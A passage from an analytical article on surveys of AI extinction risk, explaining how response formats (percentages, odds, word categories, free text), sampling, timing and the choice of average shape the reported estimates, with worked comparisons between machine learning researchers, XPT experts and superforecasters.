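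- **The format.** Respondents chose bins with labels such as "roughly a coin flip", while the researchers wrote their own percentages.
- **The date.** AI had advanced considerably in the more than two years between the surveys.
- **The setting.** The audience answered at the event itself, while the researchers reached the extinction question at the end of a long survey about AI progress.

The law of total probability limits how much of the gap the word "unimpeded" could explain. A researcher who gives an unconditional risk of 5% can consistently give 50% for unimpeded development only if they think there is at most a 10% chance that development will be unimpeded. If they think that chance is 50%, their highest consistent answer is 10%. The assumption alone could therefore close the gap only for researchers who were almost sure that someone would intervene. Respondents may not be that consistent,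 and mentioning unimpeded companies could make the danger more vivid. Measuring that effect would require a split-sample experiment in which half the respondents saw the added sentence.

The added assumption does not explain the rise in the median from 50% to 70%, because the wording was the same before and after the talk. The rise also overstates the change, because the median moved from one bin to the next. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the bins, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer.

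The talk is the most likely reason for the increase. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Of the 15 who had known a little about the subject, 9 raised their answer and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their answer and 2 lowered it. But everyone heard the talk, so there was no comparison group. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that respondents may have felt pressure to report a higher risk after hearing an argument for it.

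## Matching the response format: percentages, odds, categories and free text

Two surveys can cover the same outcome, time horizon and conditions and still produce very different figures because people answered in different formats. The most extreme example comes from two surveys of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in connection with the XPT.

### The public's answers in percentages and in odds

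In the first survey, 912 college graduates answered some of the tournament's questions in percentages. According to Williams, they came largely from Britain and the United States. Their median estimates for extinction by 2100 were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI, both between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this made him wonder at first whether the Institute had learned anything by asking the other two groups.

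The Institute then gave the same group a different version. People first read ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then answered by filling in the X in "1 in X".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percentages, no examples | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
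|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

For comparison, the largest ratio between experts and superforecasters on the tournament's AI questions was 200.

The examples and the format changed together, so the difference can't be attributed to either one alone. Either could plausibly have a large effect. The examples reminded people how rare some events are, while "1 in X" is a form most people know from lotteries and freak accidents. People were also answering for the second time, which may have made them reconsider. Separating the effects of the examples and the format would take four randomly assigned groups, one for each combination of percentages or odds, with or without examples. The Institute has results for only two of these combinations.

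The medians don't show how many people changed their answers. In the first survey, at least half of the group put the probability of extinction from AI at 2% or less. If only those people had switched to 1 in 30 million or less, the median would have fallen as far, even if everyone else had kept answers of 10% or 50%.

The lower figures are not necessarily closer to what people believe. In a further survey, the Institute removed the rarest examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest number shown. Karger thought they might be very bad at judging small probabilities, or might only be trying to say that the risk is very low. Someone who would pick the lowest number on any list is not estimating the risk, because their answer depends on which numbers are listed.

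As a probability of extinction from any cause, 1 in 15 million is also almost certainly too low. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which implies a roughly 1 in 13,000 chance of extinction over 78 years, before counting any danger that humans create. For the public's figure to be right, humans would have to be over a thousand times safer than a typical mammal. The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from non-human causes alone at 0.0043%, about 650 times the public's figure for all causes. These comparisons don't show that 5% is correct, but they are a reason not to assume that the odds version was the one that revealed people's real views.

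### Why the format changes the answer

Some formats leave almost no room for small probabilities. On a 10-centimetre line from 0 to 1, a probability of 1% is a millimetre from zero, and one in a million is a ten-thousandth of a millimetre from it. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project in which medical experts marked probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus on such a line, labelled only at 0, 0.5 and 1. They marked several probabilities on the same line and tended to space them neatly. People who rate several dangers this way will probably place the least likely ones too far from zero.

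The experts in that project also tried to imagine 100 patients with particular characteristics, but found this very difficult because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. A group of 100 also can't represent small risks well, because one patient is already 1%. Wide bins have the same problem. The lowest option in the Harvard survey was "under 5%", so someone who shared the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38% would have chosen the same bin as someone who thought the risk was 4%.

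People who type their own percentage face no such floor, and the public did use small numbers in the XPT's first survey. Their median for extinction from AI was 0.001% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. The thousandfold jump between 2030 and 2050 is hard to explain as a judgement about AI alone. People may write a tiny number for something they consider practically impossible, and at least 1% for anything they regard as a real possibility, with little in between.

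Rounding widens the gap between percentages and odds because it distorts a median far more in odds. In ESPAI, answers bunched at 5% and 10%, so a few people could double a median by moving to the next popular answer. In odds, the popular answers are probably 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in a million and so on, so moving to the next one changes an estimate at least tenfold.

Another popular answer is 50%, which some people give when they don't know. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin described this in 1999, and researchers call the resulting excess of 50% answers the fifty-fifty blip. It affects means much more than medians. As an illustration, if one in ten of ESPAI's respondents wrote 50% for this reason, leaving them out would lower the mean for the general version from 16.2% to about 12.4%. The median would probably stay at 5%, because so many people answered exactly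 5%.

The numbers in examples can act as anchors, pulling estimates towards them. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at an irrelevant number and then estimate what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. A list of examples that includes the odds of becoming president could pull estimates of extinction risk down in the same way.

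Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million, then moved to about 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The actual figure is around 1 in 50,000. Here the example raised an estimate that was too low. Examples of rare events lower answers when people start from a much higher number, as most of the public did with extinction.

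Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction, but researchers can test which response format gives more accurate answers about events with known frequencies, such as bee stings, lightning strikes and falling fridges. They can then hope that the same format also improves extinction forecasts. In 2024 Karger described an experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking had produced more accurate forecasts of rare events. Only a few hundred people had taken part by then, and Karger did not yet know whether the result would hold.

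The direction of the error is also uncertain. Morris, writing with the Institute, notes that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. If so, a survey about extinction raises the estimates it is meant to measure. As a remedy, the Institute has considered giving people a comparison, such as the risk of a lightning strike, and asking only whether the risk in question is higher or lower. Respondents would then not have to invent a number, though the choice of comparison could still influence their answers.

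### Whether a researcher's 5% could mean something far smaller

If college graduates' estimates can fall from 5% to 1 in 15 million, the machine learning researchers who wrote 5% in ESPAI might also have meant something much smaller. AI Impacts has considered this objection and thinks it is probably not a big problem.

One of its arguments is that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, but who feels obliged to write a whole number, would round to 0% or 1% and is unlikely to write 5%. The XPT's results don't refute this, because the people who had answered 2% or less could account for the whole fall in the public's median for AI. AI Impacts accepts that many of its respondents' answers of 0% and 1% might stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but replacing them with such fractions would not change the median.

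AI Impacts also points to the rest of the distribution. Many researchers answered well above 5%, and it would be strange if they were sincere while those who wrote 5% meant almost zero. ESPAI's published figures allow a stricter test. In the general version, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more. If they meant those answers, the true median could be below 1% only if about half of all respondents meant less than 1%. That would be nearly all of the 53% who answered below 10%, including nearly everyone who wrote 5%. In the loss-of-control version, 51% answered 10% or more, so the median would still be 10% even if every other respondent had meant zero.

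This objection matters even less for the mean. If the answers below 10% averaged 3%, replacing all of them with zero would lower the mean for the general version only from 16.2% to 14.6%.

The weakest point in the reply is that these calculations depend on taking the higher answers at face value. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, once called herself an optimist about extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%. If people use 15% to express optimism, an answer of 10% may not mean 10% either. Machine learning researchers work with probabilities more than most people do, but they may still be careless with them in a survey.

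Finally, AI Impacts argues that estimates should fall as people think more about the subject and come across other rare events to compare it with. But researchers who had thought a lot about the social impact of very advanced AI gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. This is weaker evidence against the argument than it looks, because people who are already worried about AI are likely to think about it more. They may also have read about AI for years without comparing its risks with those of rare events such as lightning strikes.

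The arguments make it unlikely that the median researcher meant one in a million, but a smaller error is much more plausible. Someone who writes 5% may mean little more than "unlikely, but worth taking seriously", and might have written 1% or 2% on a different scale. An error of that size would considerably narrow the gap with the superforecasters' 0.38%.

#### What experts and superforecasters might do

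As of September 2024, the Institute had not given the odds version to experts or superforecasters. In October 2025, AI Impacts knew of only one observation of the effect, in the XPT's survey of the public. The format's effect on experts and superforecasters, the two groups that matter most in these comparisons, is therefore unknown.

There are reasons to expect a smaller effect. Superforecasters did not treat 1% as a floor when they answered in percentages. Excluding answers of exactly zero, their highest estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that experts and superforecasters were much more accurate than educated members of the public on the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Better forecasters may be less affected by the response format, although accuracy on ordinary questions does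 not test skill with tiny probabilities.

Even a smaller effect could change the comparison. If switching to odds lowered the AI experts' 3% by a factor of 1,000 and the superforecasters' 0.38% by a factor of 10, the experts would be at 0.003% and the superforecasters at 0.038%, making the superforecasters the more worried group. There is no evidence that this would happen, but a thousandfold drop would still be hundreds of times smaller than the public's. The AI experts' answers for 2100 mostly lay between 0.1% and near certainty, with only two far below that range, so they could fall further than the superforecasters' answers.

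### Polls that offer words instead of numbers

Most polls of the public avoid these problems with small numbers by offering a few phrases to choose from, but their results are the shares of people who chose each phrase rather than probabilities.

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults in October 2025. The table compares their answers with those from the Public First poll that The Express Tribune reported and from two Rethink Priorities polls. Rethink Priorities recorded answers in words in April 2023 and as percentages in June, and weighted both sets to match the population.

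| Poll of US adults | Outcome and time horizon | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | AI causes human extinction within 10 or 50 years | Words for likelihood | 66% "not at all likely" within 10 years, 46% within 50 |
| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Percentage | Median 15%, mean 26% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | AI destroys humanity one day | Words for likelihood | 53% "somewhat" or "very" likely |
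| Public First, September 2026 | Advanced AI destroys humanity eventually | Words for the size of the risk | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% "moderate" |

The share of people who call an event likely can change while their estimates stay the same. Imagine ten people who put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30%, 50% and 80%. If they call anything from 10% upwards "somewhat likely", a poll will find that half of them think the event likely. If they use the phrase only from 40% upwards, the poll will find that 20% do. The median estimate is 7.5% in both cases. The poll's result depends partly on where people draw the line, which the poll didn't ask about.

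Many people seem to call an event "likely" even when they think its probability is well below 50%. In the 2023 YouGov poll, 44% said AI was likely to cause the end of the human race and 70% said the same of nuclear war, so at least 14% called both likely. Humanity can end only once, so these people cannot consistently have meant that each was more likely than not, unless they imagined AI starting a nuclear war.

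The Yahoo/YouGov poll has a similar overlap. According to Android Central, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. Since 53% expected that AI will probably destroy humanity, at least 14% must have given both answers. Both statements could be true, because AI weapons could destroy humanity without surpassing human intelligence. But the overlap suggests that many people call anything they can imagine happening "somewhat likely".

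Public First's labels are even harder to convert to numbers. "Almost certain" describes an event's probability, while "moderate" and "significant" describe the size of a risk, which also depends on how bad the event would be. As with YouGov's levels of concern, the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk may therefore include many people who think extinction is very unlikely. For the same reason, the increase from Yahoo/YouGov's 53% to Public First's 63% eleven months later does not show that Americans became more worried.

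Category polls work better for comparing people who answered the same question. In the Public First poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. If both groups understand the categories the same way, this is good evidence that their views differ, but it gives little indication of how large the difference is in terms of probability.

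#### Setting the words beside Rethink Priorities' 15%

Rethink Priorities' June poll is the closest thing to a probability estimate from the American public as a whole, but it shows how poorly a single figure describes such answers. The median was 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of Americans would have answered exactly zero. Very high answers raised the mean to 26%.

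In the April poll, 46% thought extinction from AI "not at all likely" in the next 50 years. That figure is a fairer match for a question about 2100 than the 66% who said the same about the next 10 years. If those 46% held the same views as the 46% who gave the lowest percentages in June, "not at all likely" covered everything up to nearly 15%. The deadlines differ, so this is only a rough guide, but it fits Khan's use of 15% as an optimistic number. The two polls may have recorded much the same opinion, which sounds more alarming in percentages than in words.

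Surveys that both ask for percentages can still get quite different results. For extinction from AI by 2100, Rethink Priorities' poll had a median of 15%, compared with 2% in the XPT's first survey. The XPT surveyed college graduates, mostly before ChatGPT made AI a daily topic in the news. Rethink Priorities' poll also presented a public statement, signed by prominent AI researchers, that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. People who read it before giving their estimates may have taken the danger more seriously.

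Adding numbers to the words would make category polls easier to compare. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested schemes that assign a range of numbers to phrases such as "likely" in an experiment with 1,202 participants. Participants' interpretations matched the scheme more closely when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw only words. They also distinguished low probabilities from high ones better and were less prone to the fifty-fifty blip. The participants were interpreting probabilities rather than estimating the risk of extinction, so the benefit in an opinion poll could be smaller.

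### Answers in free text

An open question has no scale or list of options, so people write whatever comes to mind. In 2025 a team at University College London surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, asking "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports results for 3,718 answers, which the team sorted into topics by hand. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. The most common topics were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

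Karanam presents the 3.4% figure as a corrective to media hype about extinction. It is compatible with ESPAI's 5% because the two figures measure different things. The 3.4% is the share of researchers who mentioned the topic when asked for their greatest worry, while the 5% is the median probability that researchers in ESPAI gave to extinction or disempowerment.

A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 5% and be certain that criminals already use AI for fraud. If asked for their greatest worry, they could reasonably name fraud, because it is happening now and seems easier to do something about. If every researcher thought like this, ESPAI's median would be 5% and nobody would mention extinction in the London survey. Conversely, someone who puts extinction at 0.1% might name it as their greatest worry because nothing else would be as bad.

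The American public shows the same pattern. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, only 4% named AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. Yet two months later, the public's median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was 15%.

The 3.4% also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. Another 4.0% mentioned the alignment or control of AI, 2.0% advanced AI, 1.6% safety in general and 1.0% human disempowerment. One answer filed under safety was that human-level AI is approaching and "we are not ready". The five topics add up to 12%. The true share is probably a little lower, because the percentages for all topics total about 137%, so many answers must have been counted under more than one. Grouping related topics would raise the share for other worries too. Nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious, mistaken, excessive or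 uncritical use, so how people use AI would remain the larger concern.

AI Impacts adds that only 4% of the people invited to the London survey responded, compared with 15% for ESPAI in 2023. AI Impacts runs ESPAI, the rival survey, but the low response rate is still a fair reason for caution. However, the difference between 3.4% and 5% doesn't need to be explained by response rates, since the same respondents could have produced both figures.

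#### Unprompted answers from the public

Free-text questions are better for finding out whether people think of AI as a danger at all. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An estimated 9% of the British public would mention AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. When YouGov asked British respondents in 2023 to choose up to three causes from a list, about 17% chose AI.

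The list may have had a larger effect than these figures suggest. Most people in YouGov's poll seem to have picked only two causes, while nearly everyone in Rethink Priorities' survey gave three. The extra answer should have raised each cause's share in the free-text responses, as it may have done for climate change, which rose from 38% to 58%, but AI's share fell. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find the danger plausible only once someone mentions it, or may worry about looking silly if they bring it up themselves.

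The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works on public awareness of these dangers, has used almost the same open question since December 2022. It counts people as aware of the risk if their three answers include AI, robots or computers. About 7% of American respondents met this test in an early survey, and 24% did in a recent one. The recent survey had about 300 respondents, giving a margin of error of around 5 percentage points, so the increase is too large to be due to chance alone. Many more Americans now connect AI with extinction, but someone who lists AI third may still think there is almost no chance that it will cause extinction.

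## Separating wording from sample, date and averaging

Two surveys can ask the same question in the same format and produce different figures. Different kinds of people may have responded, AI may have advanced between the surveys, one group may have had longer to prepare, or the answers may have been averaged differently. The table shows how each of these differences can be mistaken for an effect of the wording or of the group surveyed.

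| What differs | How it can pass for a wording effect | How it can pass for a group effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Two surveys of AI researchers use different questions, but also attract different researchers | Worried people are more likely to respond in one group than in the other |
| Date | A new survey changes the wording, but opinion has also changed since the old one | One group answered in 2022 and the other in 2026 |
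| Preparation | Only the people who received one version of a question also received background papers | One group answered in minutes and the other after months of debate |
| Averaging | A report gives the mean for one question and the median for another | A report gives the mean for one group and the median for another |

### Who answered the researchers' survey

ESPAI's 5% comes from the 15% of invited researchers who took part in 2023. If researchers who worry about AI were more willing to respond, the figure overstates concern in the field, and some of the gap between machine learning researchers and superforecasters is due to who responded.

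Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported several researchers' objections. Some critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that sees AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer after reading the questions, many of which he thought took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not respond because she rarely takes on work for strangers who email her. She suspected such surveys attract junior researchers and people keen to be heard.

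Dietterich also objected that some questions told respondents to assume that machines will outperform people at every task. This objection applies to the "extremely bad" question but not to the three extinction versions, so it cannot explain their medians. His refusal is a more serious problem for the survey, because if many sceptics decline for the same reason, the survey loses low answers.

It is hard to find out what non-respondents would have said. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an attempt in a much older survey, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had refused to answer because he thought it biased. The researchers picked 28 non-respondents at random, pressed them by email and got three answers. All three expected human-level AI earlier than the mean of those who had already replied, so they were not sceptics whose views the survey had missed. But they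 may not resemble the 25 who still didn't answer.

AI Impacts replies that most people could not have chosen whether to take part based on their views about extinction. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. In 2022 AI Impacts also tried different logos and affiliations on its invitations and found no systematic effect on the response rate.

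Its best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, so it can hardly have been their reason for taking part. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, so highly concerned respondents did not produce that figure. However, leaving out concerned respondents does not correct for the absence of the sceptics who declined. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents for their reasons in 2024, two of the 12 who answered said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

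Grace and colleagues also compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, which fits Mitchell's suspicion about junior researchers. The figures were 61% for people in industry, 66% for women and 84% for people in Asia. Most of these characteristics had little connection with people's views. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but made up only about a tenth of the sample. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a higher median for extinction, so underrepresenting them would make the survey's figure too low.

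These checks make a large bias unlikely, but a small one could still move the median. In ESPAI, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. If fewer than 49% of the non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%, perhaps at another popular answer such as 2% or 3%. It would fall below 1% only if more than half of the non-respondents gave answers below 1%.

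*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that, among the AI experts surveyed, those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worry may lead them to learn about it. Either way, two samples of "AI experts" can give different answers because one contains more people who know the safety literature.

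### Who took part in the XPT and the safety leaders' survey

In the XPT, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate (51% versus 19%), and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to take extreme scenarios seriously.

An extreme case shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 12 of the 29 AI experts had attended such a meetup, about the same share as among all the experts, and that these 12 gave the highest answers. The median of the other 17 would then be the ninth-lowest answer of the 29. Apart from two very low answers, the AI experts' estimates for 2100 were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to near certainty, so the ninth-lowest would be about 0.5%. The ratio of the AI experts' median to the superforecasters' would fall from 8 to about 1.4. The real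 effect is almost certainly smaller, since people who attend meetups do not all give the highest answers.

A better sample would not necessarily exclude people who have contact with effective altruism. Many people who study existential risk have some, so excluding them would also remove much of the expertise. Two participants also questioned how the superforecasters were selected. One believed that the organisers had counted them as a superforecaster by mistake, and the other suspected that the selection had not been very strict.

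One critic of the safety leaders' survey argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, told them to read memos by central figures in that circle, and then presented their answers as the views of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

An organiser agreed that the attendees were selected in this way and considered it fair for an event about existential risk, but doubted that the memos had much influence, because many people had probably completed the survey before reading them. Soon after the memos went online, the organisers also began prioritising them by attendees' votes. The complaint about the memos mainly concerned how the field should divide its resources, so it has less bearing on the 25% estimate for extinction or disempowerment.

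The selection affects the 25%, but the size and direction of the error depend on which group the figure is meant to represent. It is clearly too high as an estimate of what AI researchers in general think, but it could be too high or too low for people who work on AI safety. Another commenter listed several groups that the selection missed, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. Including more campaigners would probably raise the median, while including more academics would probably lower it.

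### How far opinion can move between surveys

The surveys of experts and forecasters compared here run from 2022 to 2026. The XPT closed a month before ChatGPT was released, and the safety leaders answered more than three years after the release. Any difference between the two groups' estimates could therefore be partly due to when they were surveyed.

LEAP has measured such a change by asking the same panellists, in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, to estimate how important AI will be by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), level 8 is one of the century (such as electricity), and level 9 is one of the millennium (such as agriculture). The table gives the results for people who answered both times, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*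 (2026).

| Mean expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 levels in nine months. If one survey had asked only experts in 2025 and another only superforecasters in 2026, the two groups would have seemed to agree, at 7.86 and 7.89. With the dates reversed, the gap would have been 0.56. Neither comparison would have measured the gap between the groups at any one time.

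Individual forecasts also moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. Among those who answered twice, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level. If the survey had recruited new people each time, it would have been hard to distinguish a shift this small from a change in the sample.

The scale measures importance, whether good or bad, so these results can't be used to update an old estimate of extinction. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. People can expect AI to matter more without expecting it to be more dangerous. In ESPAI, too, the year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, but their answers about extinction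 and disempowerment hardly changed.

The superforecasters' 0.38% has therefore not necessarily risen since 2022, even though AI has advanced. They do seem to expect AGI sooner. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In LEAP's 2026 survey, they gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with 2047 as the median year if that happens. The LEAP answers imply a chance of about 40% by 2047, roughly twice the XPT figure, although the definitions differ. Whether their extinction estimate has also risen depends on how much of their doubt was about AGI arriving in time.

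### Minutes, months and background papers

According to Grace and colleagues, respondents took a median of about 16 minutes to complete ESPAI. The XPT's participants had four months but many other subjects to cover. One superforecaster complained that the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions, and would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as when AGI would become dangerous.

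The XPT's question on AI risk also came with background papers that listed earlier estimates. Of the seven figures, four were exactly 5%. The others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. A commenter suggested that experts had anchored on these numbers more than superforecasters had. One participant, whose own estimate was 22%, suspected that others had treated 10% as the pessimists' position and had not wanted to go above it. If both are right, the papers raised low answers and lowered high ones.

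Both XPT groups saw the same list of papers, so the list can explain the gap between them only if they reacted to it differently. The list is a bigger problem when comparing the XPT with ESPAI, which did not show its respondents one. The debate changed few minds, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the papers, because participants had them while making their forecasts. To measure that effect, the organisers would have had to withhold the list from a random half of the participants.

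### What the choice of average does

The median and the mean often differ widely for extinction forecasts, and some analysts use a third average, the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* answers. For answers of 0.01%, 1% and 25%, the median is 1%, the mean is 8.7% and the geometric mean is 0.63%. The mean depends mostly on the highest answer, while the geometric mean gives the same weight to an answer ten times too low as to one ten times too high.

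The XPT has 163 answers from superforecasters, AI experts and other specialists on extinction from AI by 2100. Seven are exactly zero. The table gives three averages of the other 156, with each answer first converted into a constant risk per year from 2023 to 2100.

| Average | Risk per year | Same risk over 78 years |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.0055% | 0.43% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% |
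| Mean | 0.120% | 8.9% |

The mean risk per year is 22 times the geometric mean, so the choice of average matters more here than the factor of 8 between experts and superforecasters. The mean of the original answers would be somewhat lower than 8.9%, because converting to yearly risks gives extra weight to the highest ones. The highest answer, about 92%, adds 0.56 percentage points to the mean of the group of 163, which is more than the superforecasters' median.

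Answers of zero cause the opposite problem, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers are. Analysts usually leave zeros out or replace them with a small number, and both choices affect the result. Leaving out the seven zeros gives a geometric mean of about 0.43%. Replacing each with one in a million lowers it to about 0.30%, and replacing each with one in a quadrillion lowers it to about 0.12%. Six of the seven zeros came from superforecasters, so leaving them out also makes the two groups look closer than they are.

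The median is the safest choice for comparing groups because it does not depend on how far answers lie from the middle. Zeros have little effect on it, and it is the same whether the highest answer is 50% or 92%. Most of these surveys also publish the median. The mean suits someone who wants to give every respondent's probability equal weight, including those of the few people who think extinction very likely.

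### How widely people disagree within a group

The middle 90% of the XPT's nonzero answers on extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, a ratio of roughly 390,000. The corresponding ratio for extinction from nuclear war was about 6,000. The AI experts' median differed from the superforecasters' by a factor of only 8, so a person's group is a weak predictor of their answer.

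The AI experts disagreed even more about extinction by 2030. Their answers covered about ten orders of magnitude, so the highest was about ten billion times the lowest. Fifteen specialists in general existential risk agreed much more closely about 2100, with answers that varied by only one or two orders of magnitude, but they were also deeply divided about 2030.

The median of a small group is unreliable when answers vary widely, though a gap between medians can still be meaningful. If the 29 AI experts were a random sample of such experts, the median of the whole population could plausibly lie anywhere between their ninth-lowest and ninth-highest answers, or roughly 0.5% to 11%. That is between just over 1 and about 30 times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. The experts' medians were higher than the superforecasters' on all six of the tournament's AI questions, but the same people answered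 all six, so this adds less certainty than six separate samples would.

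## Worked comparisons: how much of each gap wording explains

Splitting a gap into a wording effect and a group effect requires knowing how one group would answer the other group's question. Surveys have measured something close to this for some pairs of groups. The other comparisons rely on rough estimates, so their results are less reliable.

### The procedure

Call one group's median on its own question A and the other group's median on a different question B. The missing figure, A′, is what the first group would answer to question B. The gap then splits into two parts:

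A/B = (A/A′) × (A′/B)

A/A′ is the wording effect and A′/B is the group effect. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each part becomes a share of the whole:

log(A/B) = log(A/A′) + log(A′/B)

In practice there are four steps:

1. Divide the higher median by the lower one to get the ratio gap, and take its logarithm.
2. Find the ratio between the same two groups, or the closest available stand-ins, when both answered identical wording. Take its logarithm too.
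3. Divide the second logarithm by the first. The result is the share of the gap that remains when the wording is the same.
4. List everything that the rest of the gap could contain. It will usually include differences in sample, date and preparation as well as wording.

A share above 100% means the difference in wording made the gap look smaller than it is. A negative share means the group with the lower estimate would give the higher one if both groups answered the same question.

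Because a probability cannot exceed 100%, ratios of probabilities compress differences when one of the figures is large. Odds, the probability divided by one minus the probability, have no upper limit. The Harvard audience's 50% is 10 times the machine learning researchers' 5% as a probability, but 19 times as odds. When both figures are only a few percent, the two methods give nearly the same ratio.

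### Why the order of adjustments matters

The questionnaire after the XPT gives a rare case in which two groups answered the same question for two dates. Participants assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070 and estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. Hadshar reports these medians:

| Extinction, assuming AGI by 2070 | By 2100 | By 2200 | Later date ÷ earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|
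| Superforecasters | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| AI experts | 6% | 7% | 1.2 |
| Experts ÷ superforecasters | 6 | 2.3 | |

The experts' estimate of 7% by 2200 is seven times the superforecasters' 1% by 2100. On a logarithmic scale, the difference in dates explains only 8% of that gap if both groups are compared at 2100, using the experts' 6% for that date, but 56% if they are compared at 2200, using the superforecasters' 3%.

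Both calculations are correct. They differ because adding a century changes the superforecasters' estimate much more than the other group's. Their average, 32%, describes neither group, so a range from 8% to 56% is more informative. Anyone who can calculate only one end of the range should say which group's answer they changed.

The assumed condition can also affect groups unevenly. When the questionnaire asked respondents to assume transformative AI, defined by very fast economic growth, instead of AGI, the experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' stayed at 1%. Changing the assumption therefore reduced the ratio between the two medians from 6 to 3.

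Most comparisons involve several differences at once. If two surveys differ in three points of wording and in who answered, there are 24 orders in which to adjust for them, and surveys have rarely measured the figures needed for even one order.

### Machine learning researchers and superforecasters

The machine learning researchers' median of 5% in ESPAI is 13 times the superforecasters' 0.38% in the XPT. The XPT's AI experts answered the same question as the superforecasters and gave 3%, which is 8 times as high. If those experts can stand in for machine learning researchers, the calculation is:

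- full gap: log(5 ÷ 0.38) = 1.12
- gap under identical wording: log(3 ÷ 0.38) = 0.90
- share that remains: 0.90 ÷ 1.12 = 80%

The other 20% is the step from 3% to 5%, a factor of 1.7, which mixes differences in wording with other differences. ESPAI's question included disempowerment and had no deadline. Its respondents were also different people from the XPT's experts, and they answered a year later, in minutes instead of months, and without rewards for accuracy.

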